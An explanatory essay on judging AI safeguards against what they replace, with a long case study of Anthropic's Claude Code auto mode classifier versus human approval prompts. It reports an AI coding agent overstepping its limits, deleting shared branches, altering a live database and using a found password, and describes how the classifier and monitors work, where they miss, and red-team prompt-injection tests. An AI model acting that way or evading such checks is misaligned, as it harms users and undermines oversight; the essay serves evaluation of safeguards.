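# When a flawed AI safeguard should replace an existing one: comparing AI defences with what they replace

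## What it means to compare a safeguard with what it replaces

An AI safeguard is software that uses a trained model to find harmful items among mostly harmless ones, then blocks them, removes them or passes them to a person. Social networks use such systems to check posts, banks to check payments and security firms to check files. All of these systems make mistakes, and so does the incumbent, which is whatever did the job before. The incumbent may be a team of reviewers, a list of fixed rules, an older tool or nothing.

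Whether to switch on a filter that misses one harmful item in six depends on what it replaces. If nothing blocked harmful items before, the filter stops five in six that used to get through. If it replaces careful reviewers who missed only one in twenty, misses more than triple. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about a filter with roughly this miss rate, Anthropic wrote that whether the rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The baseline is what the filter is compared against, and there are several to choose from.

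### The nirvana fallacy

Economists use the term "nirvana fallacy" for the mistake of judging a real arrangement against an ideal one. The idea goes back to Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969), which attacked a paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention, so the government or some other body not run for profit would have to pay for research. Demsetz replied that examining the market alone cannot show whether a government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other.

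Demsetz wrote of a "nirvana approach" (the term "nirvana fallacy" came later) and preferred a "comparative institution approach", which means choosing among arrangements that could really exist. He thought the nirvana approach was prone to three errors, and people make a closely similar version of each when arguing about safeguards.

The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to find fault with one arrangement and assume that the alternative has none. A company commits it if it counts its reviewers' mistakes and then buys an AI filter without counting the filter's. So does a critic who lists the filter's mistakes and assumes that the reviewers make fewer. The "free lunch" fallacy is to call an arrangement deficient because it leaves some risk in place, even when removing that risk would cost more than it is worth. Demsetz compared such risks to iron ore that miners leave in the ground because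 it is too expensive to dig out. A platform would miss less if three people read every post, but their wages could exceed the value of what they catch. The "people could be different" fallacy is to rely on people being better than they are, for example by expecting a reviewer to be as alert in the eighth hour of a shift as in the first.

In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz allows an ideal as a yardstick, provided that every practical alternative is measured against it. An error count is a yardstick of this kind, because it measures how far both the AI and the incumbent fall short of a perfect filter. The argument does not favour the AI, since "no filter is perfect" is also true of bad filters.

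### Counting the mistakes

Two rates describe the mistakes of a filter that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful items that it lets through. The false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless items that it flags. People who act on the flags usually care more about precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful.

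Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful. The existing safeguard catches 60% of the harmful posts and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. A new AI filter catches 80% and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

| | Incumbent | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught (of 10,000) | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Misses | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| False alarms (of 990,000 harmless posts) | 9,900 | 4,950 |
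| Precision | 38% | 62% |

The AI does better on every line. Even so, more than a third of its flags are wrong, because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1 and half a percent of a very large number is still a lot of posts. With base rate $b$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}.$$

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless here. The AI scores 99.3% and the existing safeguard 98.6%. A platform with no filter at all would score 99%, higher than the existing safeguard, because it is right about every harmless post.

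Real systems with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had a range of language models judge about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and Google's Gemma-2-9B had similar accuracy, at 85% and 83%. But gpt-4.1-mini missed 25% of the harmful items and flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while Gemma missed under 8% of the harmful items and flagged 27% of the harmless ones. At the extremes, one model flagged 85% of harmless items and another missed 54% of harmful ones.

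Hu sensibly balanced the test so that a model could not score well by flagging everything, but precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to precision on a platform where harmful items are rare. Gemma's true and false positive rates give a precision of 77% when half the items are harmful. If the same rates held on a platform where 1% of items are harmful, precision would be about 3%.

All of these figures also depend on a reference label, the verdict that the tester treats as correct, which is often another human judgement. Hu left out the items in one dataset that human raters had scored in the middle of the scale, which makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases a moderator would find hardest. A worse problem arises when the incumbent's own past verdicts serve as the labels. The incumbent then automatically gets a perfect score, and every case where the AI was right and the reviewers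 were wrong counts against the AI.

### Choosing a baseline

The least demanding comparison is with no safeguard. In the example, that means 10,000 misses and no false alarms, so the question is whether 8,000 catches are worth 4,950 wrongly flagged posts. This is the right comparison only when there is no existing safeguard, because even a mediocre filter can pass it.

Usually the AI would replace an existing safeguard, and it can be compared with that safeguard either as designed or as people actually use it. The designed version is the process in the handbook, in which reviewers read every post and apply every rule. Comparing the AI with this version shows whether it can match the protection that the organisation believes it has, or has promised to a regulator. Only a comparison with the safeguard as people actually use it shows what will change when the AI replaces it.

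The gap between the two can be wide. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, cites decades of research on how attention declines over long watches, and gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory worker who spots 80% of hazards when rested and 50% on the night shift. Suppose the 60% in the million-post example came from a training exercise, and tired reviewers in fact catch 40%. The AI then cuts misses from 6,000 to 2,000, twice the reduction that the handbook figure implied. Shorter shifts might also achieve much of that reduction without any AI.

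A random check is a less obvious baseline. The AI flags 12,950 posts, of which 8,000 are harmful. Inspectors who picked 12,950 posts at random would expect to find about 130 harmful ones. The difference shows how much the AI's selection adds, and some selection systems beat random checks by much less. But random checks spread the burden of inspection evenly, and nobody can learn how to avoid them. They also find harmful posts that neither the AI nor the existing safeguard would have flagged, which makes them one of the few ways to learn the base rate of harmful posts.

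A safeguard can also be compared with the best available alternative. McNeilly, in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, proposes the "Best Available Human Option", meaning the person one could get with the time, money and expertise available. McNeilly's example is a quarrel among neighbours over how to split a road-paving bill, where a lawyer would have cost about as much as the paving. This is a useful comparison, but there is no reason to restrict it to humans. If a rival model or a rewritten rule would catch 85% of harmful posts at the same false-alarm rate, the AI's advantage over the existing safeguard is a reason to replace that safeguard, but not a reason to choose this AI. McNeilly thinks the approach fails in fields such as air safety and nuclear power, where people must aim for perfection and need layers of checks. But it still seems to apply there, because aviation's existing layers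 of checks are the best available alternative, even if they are very hard to beat.

Finally, the AI need not replace anything. Comparing the AI and the incumbent together with the incumbent alone shows what the AI would add as a second pair of eyes. Radpour makes the case with simple arithmetic: if a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%, the two together miss only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$. The multiplication holds only if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. With a correlation of $r$ between them, the joint miss rate is

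$$m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

and a modest $r = 0.3$ takes it from 6% to 11.5%. In the worst case the AI misses everything that the person misses, and the joint rate is 20%, no better than the person alone. It can even get worse than that if the person stops looking because the machine is looking, a danger that Radpour acknowledges.

If the platform in the example acts whenever either method flags a post, and the two methods' mistakes are unrelated, misses fall to 800 but false alarms rise to about 14,800. Radpour regards a false alarm as mere friction compared with a missed hazard. That is fair for a warning about static electricity in a laboratory, but much less so when a false alarm takes down someone's post or freezes their money.

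### What the rates leave out

The AI in the table halves both kinds of mistake, but its two error rates would be the same even if all 4,950 of its false alarms fell on a single group of 20,000 people who each wrote one harmless post. This might happen if the group used a dialect that the model misclassifies as abuse. The incumbent's false alarms fell evenly, so about 200 people in the group, or 1%, lost a post. Under the AI, 4,950 of them would lose one, or about 25%, while everyone else's false-alarm rate would drop to zero.

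The new safeguard has a different failure mode, meaning how its errors arise and what effect they have. The first thing to ask is who bears those errors. The dialect in this example is invented, but some evidence supports the worry that errors can fall mainly on one group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts of three AI guardrails with a widely used list of forbidden words and found weak to moderate agreement beyond chance (0.25 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect). Earlier research had shown that such lists suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. The agreement doesn't prove that the guardrails wrong the same people, because the list also catches plenty of real abuse, but it is a good reason to count false alarms separately for each group. Errors concentrated in one group probably share a single cause, which an engineer may be able to remove,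 so they should be easier to fix than the existing safeguard's 9,900 scattered mistakes.

Safeguards also differ in whether their mistakes are independent. A hundred reviewers have different blind spots, so one might catch a post that another would miss, whereas a single model applies the same blind spots to all million posts. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 theoretical result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan: even if a scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker separately, everyone can be worse off when they all use it than when they rely on noisy judges who err independently.

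Running more copies of the model does not help much. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.68)$, or 1.4, independent ones. Using models from different companies may not help either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one large set of questions, against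 one third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often.

Researchers disagree about how much of the excess agreement between models is real. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two students who both fail the hard questions need not have copied from each other. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own failures, so their method cannot distinguish a fault common to all the models from a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise, and it returned as they added other companies' models.

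If a filter and its backup let the same posts through, the backup hasn't stopped those posts, whatever the reason. The dispute over the cause therefore matters to somebody running a safeguard mainly when they choose a remedy. A different model may help if the cause is a shared fault in training, but it will do little for a post that is hard for everyone.

Whether a filter's mistakes can be reversed depends as much on the appeals process and the timing of the post as on the filter itself. A platform can restore a wrongly deleted post in a minute if there is someone to appeal to, but a post about tonight's vote will still have lost its audience if it comes back tomorrow. If the reviewers the AI replaces also handled appeals, the switch can make reversible mistakes permanent even as both error rates improve.

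The person affected by a false alarm often complains, but there may be nobody to report a miss. An organisation that learns from complaints will therefore see mainly false alarms and tune the filter to reduce them. A model's stated confidence is some help in finding the misses. Hu found all six general-purpose models overconfident, and the one that flagged 85% of harmless items reported very high confidence in those verdicts. Still, for every model, sending the least confident verdicts to a human lowered the error rate among the rest.

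The last feature is whether an attacker can produce the error at will. The AI's 20% miss rate in the example applies to ordinary posts by people who aren't trying to get past it. Once a spammer finds wording that gets through, they can reuse it in any number of posts, and the AI will miss 100% of them. Human reviewers can be fooled too, but the spammer has to fool each new reviewer separately.

### Whether AI systems and people make different mistakes

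*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) observes that societies have spent centuries building defences against human error, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments after an operation. These defences work because human mistakes are predictable. They cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge and increase with fatigue, and people often know when they are out of their depth. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI errors come "at seemingly random times, without any clustering around particular topics", and with full confidence. AI can also be fooled by tricks that no human would fall for, such as a dangerous request spelled out in pictures made of typed characters. If they are right, switching to AI changes the kind of errors as well as their number, and leaves an organisation with checks designed for the old kind.

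The claim about clustering has not held up well. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, soup is on a table, somebody turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models tended to get this wrong. Across question types, difficulty for people had a correlation of 0.89 with difficulty for the best-matching model, which is hard to reconcile with random errors. However, the strongest models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87% against 71% for people, and their answers resembled human ones less.

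LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, distinguish where mistakes happen from what they look like, which the essay treats as the same thing. They compared more than 1,700 people with two open reasoning models, one of them at three levels of effort, on puzzles where the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. People and models made similar kinds of errors. Both settled for rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples, and the most common mistake for both was picking the wrong feature, such as the rightmost shape instead of the rarest. Statistical classifiers could barely tell the more accurate models' errors from human ones. But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Success rates on the 400 puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models,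 compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) found that even when models fail the same memory test trials as people, they often make different errors. When models repeated a string of digits incorrectly, they still gave the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people who made mistakes.

"Very different" is therefore too strong as a general rule, and the answer depends on the task. None of these experiments involved a safeguard, so an organisation that wants to know has to run a paired comparison, in which the AI and the incumbent judge the same items and someone matches their errors. The two miss rates cannot replace this comparison, as the example of the million posts shows. The incumbent misses 4,000 harmful posts and the AI misses 2,000. If the incumbent also misses every post the AI misses, the switch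 catches 2,000 more posts and loses none, and keeping the reviewers as well would catch nothing extra. If the two sets of misses do not overlap, the switch catches 4,000 new posts but lets through 2,000 that the reviewers used to stop, and using both would catch all 10,000.

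## Approving a coding agent's actions: a classifier against human clicks

In August 2026 Anthropic published a paired comparison of this kind, in which the existing safeguard was a person clicking "approve". It concerned Claude Code, a coding agent that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software on a user's computer. The agent can edit files, run commands and connect to other services. Most of these actions are harmless, but some can do damage. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a case where Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and another where it tried to alter a live database.

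### The permission prompt

Claude Code's original safeguard was a permission prompt, which showed the user each command or file change for approval before it went ahead. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day start to click "approve" out of habit, without reading what they approve.

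On their own, these percentages are weak evidence of fatigue. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of its individual actions. However, people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design. Neither figure measures how often users miss harmful actions, because nobody had established which actions were harmful.

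Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python command in practice allows almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off altogether. A person was supposed to check every risky action, but in practice many ran without anyone checking them.

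### How auto mode works

Auto mode hands the decision to a classifier, here a language model instructed to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier doesn't check file reads and searches, edits inside the project folder (which the user can review and undo later) or actions that a narrow rule permits, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules like the one for Python. The classifier checks other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

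The classifier starts with a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. In both steps it sees the user's messages and Claude's actions but none of Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages that Claude has read, since an attacker might have planted instructions there. A separate detector scans that material and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

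In March Anthropic gave results for three sets of actions. The first was ordinary work by its own staff. The second was a small collection of real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by using a password it found. The third was artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, ordinary actions (10,000) | Misses, overeager actions (52) | Misses, artificial data leaks (1,000) |
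|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus written reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step reviews only what the filter blocked, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the filter let through. It cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 but raised the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

This trade is better than it may look, because false alarms add up. A single one does little harm, since Claude receives the refusal, tries a safer route and usually finds one. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the prompts that auto mode was supposed to remove would return. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

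The 17% is 9 misses out of only 52 actions, a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. It also can't show how often people miss dangerous actions, since Anthropic included some of the actions because a person had refused them.

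### From no checks to the average user

Anthropic wrote in March that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the comparison. It called the classifier a substantial improvement for users who had switched the prompts off, the people auto mode was mainly aimed at, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt carefully. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), made the same comparison, and Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage.

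Once Anthropic decided to make auto mode the default, it was no longer enough for auto mode to be safer than no checks at all. The default would also reach people who had kept their prompts on, replacing that safeguard with a new one. Anthropic therefore asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is how people actually use the existing safeguard. The main comparison no longer included the careful user from the March article, who uses the prompts as intended.

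### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The study also tested auto mode on the same commands.

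The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 commands (143 minus 6) and that neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
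| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Claude Code had run a command only when the classifier and the person both approved it, the two safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but somebody would have had to answer every prompt. The classifier would have added far more to the person's approval, raising the number of commands stopped from 143 to 943.

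If people's mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, matching their 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands overall. They caught only six, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If the 1,053 trials were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 experiments. The most likely explanation is that some commands are harder than others for both people and the classifier to recognise as dangerous.

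A standard way to measure such overlap is error consistency. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a statistic called Cohen's kappa to find out whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people. (Mostly they did not. The networks resembled one another closely, but their overlap with people was little better than chance.) The method counts how often two judges are both right or both wrong, then subtracts the agreement to expect by luck. If the judges are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

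$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement actually observed. A value of 1 means that the judges fail on exactly the same items, 0 means chance, and a negative value means that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Every command in the August experiment was dangerous, so the right decision was always to block. Testers and auto mode agreed on 137 + 110 = 247 commands, or 23.5%. The agreement expected by chance is $0.136 \times 0.890 + 0.864 \times 0.110$, or 21.6%. Error consistency is therefore $(0.235 - 0.216)/(1 - 0.216)$, about 0.02.

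A judge who catches 14% and a judge who catches 89% have to disagree about most items, whatever the reasons for their errors, so the low error consistency is not evidence that people and the classifier fail for almost entirely different reasons. Even if auto mode had blocked every command that a tester refused, error consistency would have been only about 0.04, and the observed value is more than half of that. Geirhos and colleagues derived limits of this kind, and they recommend comparing judges whose performance is neither perfect nor at the level of guessing. With catch rates this far apart, the count of six is much easier to interpret than the coefficient.

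### How far the result carries

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake and were probably less careful than an engineer at work. They also knew less about the setting, and could miss details that an engineer might recognise, such as the name of a server that customers depend on. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and engineers who have used a tool for months may trust it more than a newcomer does. The net effect is hard to judge, but it would have to be very large to close the gap between 14% and 89%.

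They matter more for individual users. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so a catch rate of 13.6% could mean that everybody notices about one danger in seven. It could also mean that one person in seven reads every prompt and notices nearly every danger. In that case, auto mode would be much better for six people in seven and worse for the other one, as Anthropic's March article implied. An experiment with several dangerous commands per tester could distinguish between these possibilities.

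The commands were also plainly dangerous. This makes the testers' result look worse, because anyone who read the prompt should have refused it, and it favours a classifier whose main weakness isn't in catching such commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the experiment used. If the vendor reused a small set, the 1,053 trials would test the classifier on only a few distinct problems, even though they sampled many people. For example, if the vendor used ten commands equally often, a classifier that always missed one of them would produce about 105 of the 116 misses from that command alone.

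*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, far higher than Anthropic's March figures. The paper attributes the difference to the workload and does not consider the two results contradictory.

A more basic gap is that Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the same sample. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March makes that worry much smaller, but it comes from Anthropic's own staff and an earlier version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed to catch more. There is also no false-alarm rate for the testers, who may have refused some harmless commands.

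The other evidence on false alarms is thin. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included at least one block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work" without slowing legitimate tasks. But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would block at least one in about 10% of sessions with 26 such actions, so every block at Gusto could have been a mistake. Asking the engineers involved to judge a sample of the blocked actions would show how many blocks were mistakes.

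Anthropic tested its own product and had good commercial reasons to hope for this result, because fewer interruptions let Claude work for longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that the gap between interruptions is nine times as long as under the old default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the result more credible, but Anthropic chose the design and published a summary. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepted the main conclusion and agreed that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. However, he pointed to the 11% of commands that auto mode still allowed and wanted more independent confirmation of its resistance to attack.

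Anthropic brought in two outside groups to attack auto mode. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks used in the measurement, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

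Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to find. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time. The models were already resisting nearly all the attacks, which left auto mode almost nothing to improve. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not against the tested models or the classifier guarding them.

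As Anthropic describes them, neither exercise had people review the same attacks. Anthropic writes that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but its article gives figures for manual review only from the experiment with testers and a study of sessions from real use.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as damage to a live system. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

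These were real projects with real consequences, which the experiment lacked. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, so calculating the risk of either mode also requires the share of its sessions that were flagged. Suppose monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would involve serious harm, making auto mode slightly more dangerous. The same is true whenever monitoring flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't give the two flagging rates. They quite possibly differ, because auto mode sessions tend to run for longer without interruption and so contain more activity that monitoring could flag.

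Users also chose their own mode at that time. Anthropic was telling people to review high-stakes work by hand, so anyone who followed this advice moved their most dangerous sessions into the manual group. Part of the gap could therefore reflect differences in the work people did in each mode. Another part could come from broad approval rules, which auto mode suspends. In a manual session, a user with a rule approving Python commands might never have seen the harmful command, so the failure would have come from the settings rather than the user's judgement.

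Using a model as the grader could also bias the comparison in auto mode's favour. Auto mode allows an action only if the classifier judges it harmless or thinks the user authorised it. If the grading model tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier, it will mark some unauthorised actions as requested by the user and leave them out of the 2.4%. Manual sessions don't have this problem to the same degree, because the classifier didn't select their actions. The concern is realistic because Kim and colleagues found that language models make correlated errors. Having humans grade a random sample of all sessions would remove most of it. Without that check, the study is consistent with the experiment's result but adds only modest support to it.

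### Tired people and misread consent

Testers in the experiment stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. This is a rare direct measurement of approval fatigue. Fatigue is only part of the problem, though, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. On these figures, shorter sessions or fewer prompts would help, but people would still catch far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier.

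Auto mode fails in another way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified that Claude was about to do something dangerous, such as deleting something or overwriting shared work, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the history of a shared repository, or treat one earlier approval of a similar action as a general policy. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

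Users know better than any classifier what they consented to, because they know what they meant. A person who reads the prompt can tell that "clean up" did not include deleting a colleague's work. The August experiment gave people little chance to use this advantage, because the vendor had inserted commands that were dangerous whatever the user had meant. The finding that people add only six catches to the classifier's 937 therefore applies to obvious dangers. Users could add far more when a request is ambiguous, but only if they are paying attention.

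According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page, its later rules require an approval in conversation to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) does not lift a block, but also naming the branch can, normally for one action only. These stricter rules should reduce misses caused by misread consent, but will presumably cause more false alarms. Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for overeager actions that would show how large the reduction is.

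Users can also set limits, such as telling Claude not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces these limits by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action. In a long session, however, Claude Code shortens the conversation to save space, which can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a fixed rule instead. Auto mode therefore has a weakness that can grow as a session gets longer, even though its catch rate in the experiment did not fall.

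The two kinds of failure also interact. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who sees an action that the classifier has just refused to approve. If the user clicks "approve" out of habit, the action runs and auto mode resumes. These prompts are rare, so people may well read them more closely than routine ones, but Anthropic has published no figures on how they respond.

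Attackers can also reuse a trick that fools the classifier, as the spammer could reuse a wording that got past the filter. Willison describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks like ordinary setup, but the package steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. Most people would probably approve the command too, so the example is not an argument for going back to prompts.

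Willison proposes running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Claude Code already offers a version of this, a sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. In March Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The August experiment did not include sandboxing. A sandbox may be the best available alternative for users who can put up with the inconvenience. Users can also run auto mode inside a sandbox.

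### The rollout and the exceptions

Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal way of using Claude Code in about six months. Anthropic released it as a research preview for Team plan customers on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for users who had not chosen another setting, starting with the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). From 28 September, sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, according to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week.

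Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, still start with manual prompts, although their users can switch to auto mode. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended also start with manual prompts, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

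Anthropic also continues to recommend human review where mistakes would do the most damage. In the August article, it advises users to check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and in the documentation it warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations. Some customers in Vorwerck's article work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when Claude is working on live systems and checks each action manually. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

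These users have picked the few actions they want to examine and know why they are examining them. A tester who meets one bad command in a long series of harmless ones is in a very different position, so the 13.6% catch rate is a poor guide to how well these users do. Anthropic has not measured how much this kind of deliberate review catches, and its advice on high-stakes work depends on the answer. Repeating the experiment with engineers who had chosen to check a handful of changes to their own systems would measure it.

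## Social media moderation: language models against human reviewers

Users of Claude Code approved commands while trying to get something else done. Social networks have reviewers whose whole job is to judge posts, so the existing safeguard there should be harder to improve on. It also includes software, which finds many of the suspicious posts, removes some and sends others to the reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is now giving much of the reviewers' work to language models. YouTube made a similar change in 2020, with older software and for a very different reason.

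### YouTube sends its reviewers home

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube's software flagged suspicious videos and human reviewers decided whether they broke the rules. The reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the two options YouTube had when the pandemic sent most of those reviewers home. It could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, leaving up harmful videos they never reached, or it could let the software remove videos alone, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose the second option. This was similar to running auto mode's fast filter without the reasoning step that clears most of its false alarms.

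The removal and appeal counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the success rates come from YouTube. The first-quarter figure for reinstatements follows from these counts and rates.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
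| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

People appealed against about 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The software was making more mistakes than the old process, but it is hard to tell how many more.

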